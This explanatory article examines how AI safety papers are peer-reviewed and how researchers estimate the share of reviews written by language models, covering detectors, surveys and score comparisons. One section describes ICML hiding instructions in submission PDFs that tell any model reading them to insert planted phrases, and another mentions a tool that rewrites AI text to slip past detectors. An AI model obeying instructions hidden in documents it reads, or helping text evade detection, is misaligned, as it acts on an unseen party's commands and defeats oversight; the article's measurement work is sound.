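# How LLM-written peer review changes the quality control of AI safety research

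## How AI safety research is reviewed, and where language models enter

In peer review, experts examine research before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, the leading venues are conferences. The three largest general ones are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They review full papers, and researchers often value acceptance there at least as highly as publication in a journal.

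AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, how to prevent their misuse, and how to tell whether a system is dangerous. Much of it consists of safety claims, meaning claims that an AI system is safe, or that a method makes it safe or shows that it is safe. A safety paper submitted to a machine learning conference goes through the same review process as a paper on faster image recognition. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the people who run that process have been able to use large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text on request, for any part of it.

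### The routes to publication

How carefully a safety result is checked depends greatly on where it appears. The main track of a large conference sends each paper to several reviewers and rejects roughly three in four. Workshops, which are smaller, single-topic meetings usually held alongside a conference, accept shorter, less finished work after a lighter review. Journals allow more time and several rounds of revision, but they are slow. Alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) has had no journal of its own, though a group of researchers now plans one.

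Many papers skip these venues or appear online before being reviewed there. A preprint is a paper posted online without waiting for review, usually on the repository arXiv. Moderators there check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether it is correct. AI companies also publish reports on their own models after an internal review, which may have aims other than accuracy. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer on how the field organises itself, an anonymous former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through drafts, and says most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look. This is one person's account of one company. Researchers also post work on online forums, chiefly LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Readers there often respond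 quickly and in detail, but nobody is obliged to check a post.

The usual reason for avoiding formal review is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is a very long time at the frontier of AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has collected other reasons from safety researchers outside universities: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they do not know how to write machine learning papers, or they are too busy.

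The routes overlap, since one paper can be a preprint in January and a conference paper in July. By July many people have used it, including people who want to influence regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) traced the research articles cited in public comments on AI rules and found that 1,867 of 4,451 citations (41.9%) were to work that was still a preprint on the day of the comment. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more probably will, since many were recent. The figures cover AI research in general, so the rate for safety papers could be higher or lower.

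### How much safety research passes formal review

Three teams have counted the safety papers that conferences accept, each using a language model to help sort them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post covering ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, reports 9 safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 (6.1% of all accepted papers) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), though the 2026 count includes only ICLR and ICML. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers ten venues, including conferences on language processing and AI ethics, and reports a rise from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a wider definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability.

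| Count | Venues and years | Papers examined | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| Silva | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | 69,290 | 2,182 (3.1%) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 102,329 | 2,874 (2.8%) |

The widest definition gives the lowest share, probably because Roytburg and Miller had no ICML or NeurIPS data for 2025, the year in their period with the most safety papers. Their figure also leaves out 609 papers that mix safety with ethics.

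Nobody seems to have counted all AI safety research, including preprints, company reports and forum posts, so the share these papers represent is unknown. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because authors often post a paper while a conference is still considering it, and the paper would then be counted twice. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of the peer-reviewed literature, notes that it misses a significant portion of the field because it excludes preprints and forums. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives one small indication of how much work is peer-reviewed. It covered 50 papers relevant to the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), of which 10 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, 3 were laboratory publications and 37 were preprints. But 45 of the 50 dated from 2024 or later, so some of those preprints may not have completed peer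 review yet.

The counts are more informative about which safety topics reach the conferences. In the LessWrong post, 1,698 of the 2,328 papers fall under interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), alignment training, adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 101 concern scheming (a model covertly working against its developers), dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control (containing a model that might scheme). Silva counted 28 papers out of 2,182 on the same four topics. The difference shows how much the count depends on the classifier, but both numbers are small. Most evidence on whether a particular frontier model is dangerous probably reaches the public without going through conference review.

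### One paper's path

ICML 2026 is a convenient example because its organisers published detailed instructions. Authors submitted full papers by January 28. Review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Reviewers bid on papers in their area, and by mid-February the organisers had assigned reviewers, aiming for four per paper. Every paper also had an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees its reviews and recommends a decision.

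Reviewers then had four weeks. On ICML's form, they summarised the paper, discussed its strengths and weaknesses, and rated its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Soundness matters most for safety claims because it covers whether the evidence supports the paper's central claims. Each reviewer also gave an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

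Peer review is less thorough than outsiders may imagine. Under its *LLM Policy*, ICML expected reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, where safety papers often put their prompts and test details. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study run with the ICML organisers, reports average reviewer confidence of just under 3.6, on a scale where 3 means that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details.

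Each paper needed at least three good reviews, and if a reviewer failed to deliver, the area chair had until March 23 to find an emergency replacement. The authors then saw the reviews and wrote a rebuttal. The reviewer could follow up and the authors could answer once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters each time. Reviewers could revise their scores in response, and they also discussed the paper with the area chair where the authors couldn't see. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some reviewers raised a score to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion.

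The area chair had until April 13 to write a meta-review, which summarises the case and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML told area chairs to rely on the content of the reviews and not just on the average score. Senior area chairs discussed borderline papers with them, the program chairs made the final decisions, and authors received the decisions on April 30. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%.

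Because of these later stages, a change in reviewers' scores may not change decisions by the same amount. The NeurIPS chairs describe accepting papers that an area chair defended against the reviewers, and rejecting highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious problem the reviewers had missed.

### More papers, and reviewers who have to serve

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. According to Kim and colleagues, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews for the main track of ICML 2026, a little over five each, and the average area chair handled about 14 papers.

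Conferences have responded with reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to review other submissions. ICML required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone with four or more submissions had to serve as a reviewer, area chair or organiser. Reviewers who neglected the job risked having all of their own papers rejected without review. In 2025, NeurIPS reversed decisions in 11 cases because of such neglect. ICML 2026 also gave its top reviewers free registration.

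The rule supplies enough reviewers, but they may lack the right experience or expertise. The NeurIPS chairs write that recruiting at this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and area chairs and makes the process noisier. Even experienced reviewers, they add, may struggle with new topics whose expert communities are still forming. The chairs do not mention safety, but it plausibly has this problem, since its share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026.

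Reciprocal reviewing also means that many reviewers face a deadline and a penalty for missing it, and may have little interest in the paper. An LLM is an obvious way to get the review done. When Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML participants, reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline LLM use often blamed workload and time pressure, though they may have preferred that explanation to a less flattering one.

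### From polishing to full generation

An LLM-assisted review is one where a human used a language model to help with reading, polishing or drafting, while an LLM-generated review takes both its text and its judgement from the model. Most reported use falls well short of generating a review. Among ICML 2026 reviewers who told Kim and colleagues that they had used an LLM, 73.8% used it to edit or polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to go through related work.

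Other uses give the model more of the reviewer's work. Of the reviewers whose instructions permitted limited LLM help, 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, 24.2% used it to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 22.8% had it expand notes into full text. Another 16.2% used it to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The survey had no option for having a model write the whole review, so reviewers who did this could report it only under "other". It also excluded people whom ICML had caught breaking its rules and drew a disproportionate number of award-winning reviewers, so it probably understates the heavier uses.

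The wording of a review and the judgement in it can come from different sources. A reviewer might read the paper closely, write ten terse bullet points and ask a model to turn them into paragraphs. The model then writes the prose, but the verdict is the reviewer's own. Another reviewer might ask the model what is wrong with the paper and retype the answer in their own words. This second review looks human, but its judgement comes from the model, which is more worrying.

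Kim and colleagues sort venues' policies on LLM use in peer review into four types. Some venues ban reviewers from using LLMs, as ICML did in 2025 and the computer vision conference CVPR did in 2026. Others, including *Nature* and the ethics conference FAccT, allow LLMs only for help with language. NeurIPS 2025 also allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand concepts. A few venues, including ICLR 2026, don't ban any particular use but require reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs and take responsibility for the result. ICML 2026 had two policies at once, one banning LLMs and the other allowing limited use.

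The rules for area chairs are less clear. ICML's instructions barred them from any use of generative AI in their work, but Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM. Nearly half of the 72 who described how they used it said it was to synthesise the reviews, so for some papers a model probably summarised reviews that another model had helped to write.

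### Covert use and labelled AI reviews

When a reviewer uses a model without saying so, the review looks like any other to the area chair. ICML did not tell area chairs which policy each reviewer was following, and asked them to take a suspect review at face value unless it was poor or the evidence of AI generation was strong. Area chairs will therefore tend to count such a review as one expert's independent opinion. If two of a paper's four reviewers took their verdict from the same model, area chairs will tend to count that verdict as two independent opinions. Such overlap is plausible, since ChatGPT made up 53.1% of the tools that reviewers named in the survey.

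A venue can avoid the double counting by running the model itself and labelling the review as AI-generated. The area chair then knows what the review is, and the number of human opinions stays the same, though the review can still be wrong or sway a tired area chair. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added AI-generated reviews and discussion summaries to its human reviews, leaving evaluation and decisions to people. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing an AI reviewer that assesses soundness. EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, is more cautious and shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have responded to the human reviews.

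Venues have also offered models as aids to human reviewers. In 2025, ICLR used an AI agent to comment on reviews that people had already written, and the reviewers decided whether to revise them.

### Two products of review

ICML tells its reviewers that their work should help authors improve their papers and help the conference decide what to publish. LLM use could make reviews better for one of these purposes and worse for the other.

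A language model can write an excellent critique of a paper and still give it a score that is useless for choosing between papers. If a paper claims that a monitoring system catches nearly every attempt at sabotage by an AI agent, a model might notice that the test cases closely resemble the training cases, a serious flaw that three busy human reviewers missed, and still give the paper the same 4 out of 6 that it gives most others. The opposite can happen when a human reviewer forms a sound opinion and picks the right score, but lets a model write the comments. The score still supports a good decision, but the authors learn nothing from comments that would fit any paper on monitoring.

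A reviewer's critique may matter more in safety research than in other fields. A rejected preprint stays online, and people who already use the monitoring method will probably keep using it. If a reviewer identifies the flaw, the authors can correct the paper whether or not the conference accepts it. The decision to accept or reject matters more to readers who cannot judge the work themselves, such as officials or journalists, because they may take acceptance at a known conference as a sign that somebody has checked the claim.

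## Measuring how many reviews are written by language models

Reviewers rarely disclose that they used a language model, so researchers have to estimate how many do. They have compared the vocabulary of reviews with that of known LLM text, run AI-text detectors on individual reviews, placed hidden instructions in papers to catch models that read them, and surveyed reviewers anonymously. The estimates range from 1.5% of reviews to more than 60%, largely because the studies count different things. Some include reviewers who only had ChatGPT tidy the wording. Others aim to count only LLM-generated reviews, but a detector can't determine from the text whether the judgements are the reviewer's or the model's.

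Most of the evidence comes from ICLR, which publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. NeurIPS and ICML keep most reviews of rejected papers private.

### Counting words

Language models use some words much more often than people do. If researchers know how often each uses a word, they can work out what mixture of the two would produce the frequency in a conference's reviews:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × LLM frequency

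Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of LLM sentences, and 3% of the sentences in this year's reviews. If α is the share of review sentences that come from a model, then 0.03 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.11, which simplifies to 0.02 = 0.10α, so α = 0.2. In this example a model wrote about a fifth of the sentences, though the calculation doesn't identify which ones.

An estimate based on one word is unreliable, so the actual method uses a large vocabulary. From the word frequencies, it calculates how probable each sentence xᵢ would be if a person had written it, P(xᵢ), and if a model had, Q(xᵢ). It then finds the share of model-written sentences, α, that makes the reviews as a whole most probable, by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)] over all sentences.

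The estimate of α depends on accurate reference frequencies. In the example, suppose human reviewers have picked up the word from reading LLM text and now use it in 1.5% of their own sentences. The true α is then about 0.16, so the method overstates LLM use. If instead a newer model uses the word in only 6% of its sentences, the true α is 0.4, twice the estimate.

Weixin Liang and colleagues first applied this approach to peer review in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). They estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences: ICLR 2024 and the 2023 editions of NeurIPS, EMNLP and the robotics conference CoRL. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) gives the figure for ICLR as 10.6%. Because these are shares of text, a figure of 10% could mean that a model wrote one review in ten,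 or that every reviewer had a model rewrite a tenth of their review. The estimates are also dated, since reviewers wrote all of this text within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the same estimator to each review separately and classed a review as LLM-assisted if its α exceeded 0.15. By that rule, 15.5% of ICLR 2024 reviews and 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews were LLM-assisted, as were up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews.

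The 0.15 threshold is a choice, and a single review gives the estimator little text. ICLR 2025 reviews averaged about 447 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps twenty sentences. The reference frequencies also come from computer science abstracts and LLM paraphrases of them, and reviews probably use a somewhat different vocabulary. Because the LLM reference text is a rewrite of human text, the method should detect polishing as readily as full generation. So 26.65% is an estimate of how many reviews a model helped word, and gives little idea of how many it wrote entirely.

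The reference text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, so the method may be getting worse at detecting LLM use as reviewers switch to other models. In Sharma and colleagues' NeurIPS data, which cover mostly accepted papers, the LLM-assisted share falls from 21.1% in 2024 (3,490 of 16,575 reviews) to 17.1% in 2025 (3,797 of 22,196). Because other measurements were rising, it seems more likely that newer models used the older models' typical words less often, or that reviewers had learned to edit those words out, than that reviewers used LLMs less.

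### Classifying individual reviews

A classifier labels each review by whether a person or a model appears to have written it. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used commercial and open-source detectors to estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted.

Shen and Wang trained a classifier on ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and on imitations by DeepSeek Reasoner. They then ran it on the reviews of about 500 papers from each later year. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022, none of 1,887 from 2023, 133 of 1,818 (7.3%) from 2024, and 392 of 1,961 (20.0%) from 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose similarly but a little later, from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025.

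The near-zero counts for the early years show that the classifier seldom mistakes human writing for AI writing. It is less clear how many LLM-generated reviews the classifier misses, because it was trained on text from one model and one prompt, and most reviewers presumably used other models or prompts.

The most widely quoted estimate is that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. It comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-text detection. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that some reviews of his own papers were AI-written and offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's submissions, and Pangram took up the offer. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. The total of 75,800 reviews comes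 from Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*.

Pangram has a commercial interest in this result, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. But the company ran a sensible control, testing the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022. The detector wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully generated. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, outside researchers Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram on human reviews from 2017 and earlier, and it labelled none as AI-written or mixed. Those reviews are public, so Pangram may have trained on them, but it seems safe to say the detector rarely flags untouched human writing.

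### When a person wrote the review and a model reworded it

The 2022 control doesn't test whether a detector can distinguish reviews that a model wrote from reviews that a person wrote and a model reworded, because almost nobody was polishing reviews with an LLM in 2022. By 2025 detectors had to make this harder distinction.

To test AI-text detectors, Saha and colleagues took 3,499 human reviews and had several LLMs produce other versions: reviews written from scratch, reviews expanded from the main points of a human review, and human reviews polished for grammar and flow. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews as AI-written. Pangram's rate was 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% for those polished by a Qwen model.

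Polishing of this kind cannot explain the ICLR figure. Even if reviewers had polished all 75,800 reviews this way, a 3.1% error rate would produce about 2,350 false flags, far fewer than 15,899. But Saha and colleagues kept the polishing light by telling the models to preserve the content, withholding the paper, and discarding any review that grew by more than a quarter. With looser prompts, the models often added their own points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results as AI-written.

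Expansion affects the count more. When a model turned a reviewer's main points into a full review, the average length rose from 163 words to 679, and Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results as AI-written and 5.8% as mixed. A reviewer who has a model expand their notes, as many did at ICML 2026, will therefore almost certainly count towards Pangram's 21%, even if the verdict is entirely their own.

The 21% is best read as the share of reviews whose text came mostly from a model. The share whose judgement also came from a model is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much. Emi takes the higher scores in AI-written reviews as a sign that reviewers let the model judge the papers too, though differences between the papers or the reviewers could also explain the higher scores.

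Some AI-written reviews will also have escaped detection. Saha and colleagues ran fully AI-generated reviews through a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to look human, and the share Pangram labelled as AI-written fell from 100% to 44.6%. Pangram labelled most of the others as mixed, so it would still count them as reviews with some AI involvement.

### Errors that matter for accusations but not for estimates

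A detector can accurately estimate the share of a conference's reviews that are LLM-generated even if it is too unreliable to justify accusing an individual reviewer. Suppose it catches 97% of LLM-generated reviews and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. If it flags 21% of all reviews, the true share p satisfies 0.21 = 0.97p + 0.005(1 − p), which gives p = 0.212. The missed LLM reviews and the wrongly flagged human ones nearly cancel, so the flagged share is within a fraction of a percentage point of the true share.

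Errors that cancel out in an overall estimate still affect individual reviewers. At the same 0.5% error rate, a detector run on 75,800 human-written conference reviews would wrongly flag 379 of them, and each could lead to an accusation of misconduct. Many detectors do worse. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 788,984 AI-written reviews with matching human ones and concluded that individual reviews are hard to classify. The best open-source detector in Saha and colleagues' study caught only about 70% of the fully generated reviews in their harder test set.

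After Pangram published its count, ICLR said in a November 2025 statement that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews deserved a closer look. Area chairs would have to judge the reviews themselves, and authors could send them evidence of false claims or invented references. ICLR could also reject papers by reviewers who had submitted very poor reviews.

In a retrospective the following March, ICLR said it had run two detectors on all 76,139 submitted reviews and emailed area chairs about any review that both labelled as entirely LLM-generated. It asked the area chairs to treat this as one sign of a low-quality review, much like excessive shortness, because it did not want to punish reviewers with sound judgement who had used an LLM to help with the writing. Requiring both detectors to agree should reduce false accusations, but the same polished prose can fool both. The retrospective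 does not give the number of flagged reviews, so there is no official figure to compare with Pangram's 21%.

NeurIPS has relied more heavily on a detector, though for papers rather than reviews. NeurIPS (2026) required submissions to its position paper track, for papers that argue a viewpoint, to be substantially human-written. According to Saha and colleagues, the track rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) after scanning them with Pangram and making some further checks. NeurIPS acted only when a large share of a paper looked AI-written. A detector can check many passages in a long paper, but usually only one in a 350-word review.

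### Pangram's results at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 is especially useful because several methods were used on its reviews. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of 800 reviews through Pangram and weighted the results to represent all main-track reviews. Pangram labelled 52.2% of reviews of papers under the LLM ban as human-written (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 58.4%), compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy (31.3% to 42.7%).

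Some reviewers of the permissive-policy papers were themselves under the ban, which narrows the gap. The gap is wider among reviewers who got the policy they preferred, where Pangram labelled 59.0% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 29.0% under the permissive policy. Preferences don't explain all of the difference, because among reviewers whom ICML assigned to a policy at random, the figures were still 48.2% and 35.4%. The ban did change what reviewers did, although many ignored it.

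The remaining reviews, 47.8% under the ban, include both mixed and fully generated ones, so they are comparable with the "more than half" that had some AI involvement at ICLR 2026, not with the 21%. Some may have complied with the ban, which exempted tools such as grammar checkers that are not traditionally based on LLMs but may now leave LLM wording behind. On the other hand, Pangram labelled 74.7% of Saha and colleagues' carefully polished reviews as human, so it would miss most light polishing. The 47.8% is therefore a rough estimate of LLM use under the ban, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

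### Hidden instructions in the papers

ICML's organisers also had a check that did not depend on writing style. They hid instructions in the PDF of every submission, where a language model would read them but a person would not normally see them. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and instructed the model to include them in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the form would usually submit both phrases.

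A reviewer is very unlikely to write both phrases by chance. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at 1 in 10,000. Someone also read every flagged review to check whether the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was only mentioning them.

The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. These reviewers had all either asked for the ban or said they would accept either policy. ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 submissions tied to them.

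A flag from this check is strong evidence that a reviewer used a language model, but the lack of a flag is only very weak evidence that they didn't. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could defeat it by removing the instructions or rewording the output. Models also sometimes failed to follow the instructions, although most of those the organisers tested followed them more than 80% of the time. Correcting for an 80% success rate would raise the figure only from 1.5% to about 1.9%. Most of the gap between this and Pangram's 47.8% must therefore have other causes, such as reviewers pasting in their own drafts for polishing without uploading the paper.

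The results under the permissive policy suggest the same thing. Reviewers under this policy could openly upload papers to any tool that protected the authors' privacy, yet the check flagged only 2.9% of their roughly 34,000 reviews. ICML took no action on the flagged reviews.

NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026, after telling reviewers not to share submissions with any LLM it had not approved. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the instructions after converting a paper to a Word document, assumed that the authors had planted them, and at first rejected the paper. Another reviewer found the same instructions in all four papers assigned to her. If NeurIPS reused stock phrases across papers, a flagged review there would be weaker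 evidence of LLM use than one at ICML, since a human reviewer might well write one of those phrases unprompted.

NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, and no count of flagged reviews seems to be public. Any future count for NeurIPS 2026 could include permitted use, because the conference also ran an experiment that let some reviewers use an LLM through its own interface, and detecting LLM text in a review doesn't show whether the reviewer had permission. ICLR 2027 also doesn't seem to have published a count yet.

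### Asking the reviewers

In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited, such as having a model identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Weighting the answers to correct for the surplus of award-winning reviewers changes these figures to 23.3% and 35.9%.

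People tend to under-report breaking rules, even anonymously. The survey also came about two months after the review period, and 124 reviewers were unsure which policy they had been under. Including the reviewers whom ICML had caught would probably add only a few percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger worry. Only 1,311 of 17,886 reviewers took part, and they may have been more conscientious than average in ways that weighting by awards cannot correct.

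The survey measures the share of reviewers who used an LLM, while Pangram and the hidden instructions measure the share of reviews. Someone who used an LLM for one of five reviews counts as a user in the survey, so the share of reviews involving an LLM should, if anything, be lower than the share of reviewers. That makes the gap between the survey's 22.5% and Pangram's 47.8% harder to explain. Under-reporting probably explains some of it, and some might come from reviewers who used a grammar or translation tool without thinking of it as an LLM.

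Surveys can also reveal LLM use that no detector could find, such as when a reviewer uses an LLM to make sense of a paper but writes the review alone. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers said they had used an LLM, many of them to help understand the paper.

### Putting the figures side by side

| Method and source | Conference | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, Liang and colleagues | Four conferences, 2023–2024 | Text that an LLM substantially modified | 6.5–16.9% |
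| Word frequencies, Sharma and colleagues | ICLR 2024; ICLR 2025 | Reviews with α above 0.15 | 15.5%; 26.65% |
| Word frequencies, Sharma and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Meta-reviews with α above 0.15 | Up to 49% |
| Classifiers, Russo and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | AI-assisted reviews | At least 15.8% |
| Classifier, Shen and Wang | ICLR 2024; ICLR 2025 | Reviews that look AI-generated | 7.3%; 20.0% |
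| Pangram, Emi | ICLR 2026 | Reviews that look fully AI-generated | 21% |
| Pangram, Emi | ICLR 2026 | Reviews with any AI involvement | More than 50% |
| Pangram, Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026, ban; permissive | Reviews not labelled human-written | 47.8%; 63.0% |
| Hidden instructions, Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026, ban; permissive | Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5%; 2.9% |
| Survey, Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026, ban | Reviewers who used an LLM at all | 22.5% |
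| Survey, Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026, permissive | Reviewers who reported a prohibited use | 36.5% |

The four estimates for ICLR 2024 are fairly consistent. Two different methods put the share of LLM-assisted reviews at 15.5% and at least 15.8%, although they may not have flagged the same reviews. The classifier for fully LLM-generated reviews gives a lower figure, 7.3%. Liang and colleagues' estimate that LLMs had modified 10.6% of the text is also plausible, since an assisted review usually still contains some of the reviewer's own sentences.

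Comparisons over time are safest within one method. Both sources that cover ICLR 2024 and ICLR 2025 show a steep rise, one from 15.5% to 26.65% and the other from 7.3% to 20.0%. The 21% that Pangram found at ICLR 2026 comes from a different detector with a different definition of "generated", so it doesn't show that growth stopped.

A paper's authors care about how many of its own reviews came from a model. Of the 19,076 papers in Sharma and colleagues' ICLR 2024 and 2025 data, 10,945 (57%) had at least one LLM-assisted review and at least one without detected assistance. If Pangram's 21% of reviews were distributed at random across ICLR 2026 papers, with four reviews per paper, about 61% of papers would have received at least one review written mostly by a model, and about 20% would have received two or more.

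There seems to be no separate count of LLM-written reviews for safety papers. ICLR puts these papers in a single subject area with fairness, privacy and other societal topics, and Sharma and colleagues use that area only as a statistical control. Safety papers go to the same conferences under the same rules, so their rate of LLM-written reviews is probably close to the average, but this is an inference. The rate could be higher if, because experts are scarce, safety papers go to reviewers who need help understanding them. It could be lower if people who work on AI risk are warier of letting a model judge papers for them.

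## Comparing the scores of submitted reviews

If reviewers used LLMs only to tidy their prose, LLM-assisted reviews should give about the same scores as other reviews. Several teams have compared the submitted scores and found that LLM-assisted reviews are slightly more generous on average, with weak papers getting most of the benefit. These studies are observational, so the LLM may have caused the higher scores, or generous reviewers may be more likely to use one.

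Most of the data again come from ICLR. In 2024 and 2025 its reviewers chose from six scores: 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A 5 placed a paper just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 just above it.

### An early result from ICLR 2024

Russo and colleagues studied reviews written within about a year of ChatGPT's release. They compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers cannot explain the result. Across 3,357 papers, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher than human ones (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When two reviews of a paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher in an estimated 53.4% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

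The gap was larger for papers that human reviewers disliked. When another human reviewer had given the paper a 1, the AI-assisted review scored it 0.45 points higher than the remaining human reviews did, though the interval is wide (0.13 to 0.78).

The team then compared acceptance decisions by pairing 2,580 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers on similar topics that had none. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores matched. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose matching scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6.

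The borderline result is fragile. It is the only statistically significant result among seven score bands (p = 0.024), and across seven tests, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 16% of the time. The team's sensitivity test also shows that the result could lose significance if an unmeasured factor made one paper in each pair only slightly more likely than the other to get the AI-assisted review (52% versus 48%).

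### A regression on 74,414 reviews

Sharma and colleagues collected over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Their main analysis uses the 74,414 pairs from ICLR 2024 and 2025, because the other two conferences publish few reviews of rejected papers. They asked whether LLM-assisted reviews favour LLM-assisted papers, meaning papers whose text shows signs of LLM use. There was reason to suspect this, because other experiments had found that language models prefer text written by language models.

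The raw averages seem to confirm it. Human-written papers averaged 5.12 from human reviews and 5.37 from LLM-assisted ones, a gap of 0.25. LLM-assisted papers averaged 4.15 from human reviews and 4.78 from LLM-assisted ones, a gap of 0.63.

To adjust for differences between subject areas, the team fitted this regression:

score = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + subject area + error

P is 1 for an LLM-assisted paper and 0 for a human-written one. R is 1 for an LLM-assisted review and 0 for a human-written one. The product P × R is 1 only when both the paper and the review are LLM-assisted.

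| Term | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Score for a human-written paper with a human review, in the reference subject area | 5.145 |
| β₁ | Change if the paper is LLM-assisted and the review is human | −0.962 |
| β₂ | Change if the review is LLM-assisted and the paper is human-written | +0.253 |
| β₃ | Extra change if both are LLM-assisted | +0.376 |

An LLM-assisted review adds 0.253 points to the score of a human-written paper. For an LLM-assisted paper it adds 0.253 + 0.376 = 0.629, which raises the expected score from about 4.18 to 4.81. The extra 0.376 (β₃) is the apparent favouritism, and it is based on only 685 reviews because few papers showed signs of LLM use.

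### Why the apparent favouritism mostly disappears

The regression adjusts for a paper's subject but not for its quality. If the LLM-assisted papers that got LLM-assisted reviews were somewhat better than those that got only human reviews, they would deserve higher scores, and the regression would count that difference as an effect of LLM-assisted reviewing.

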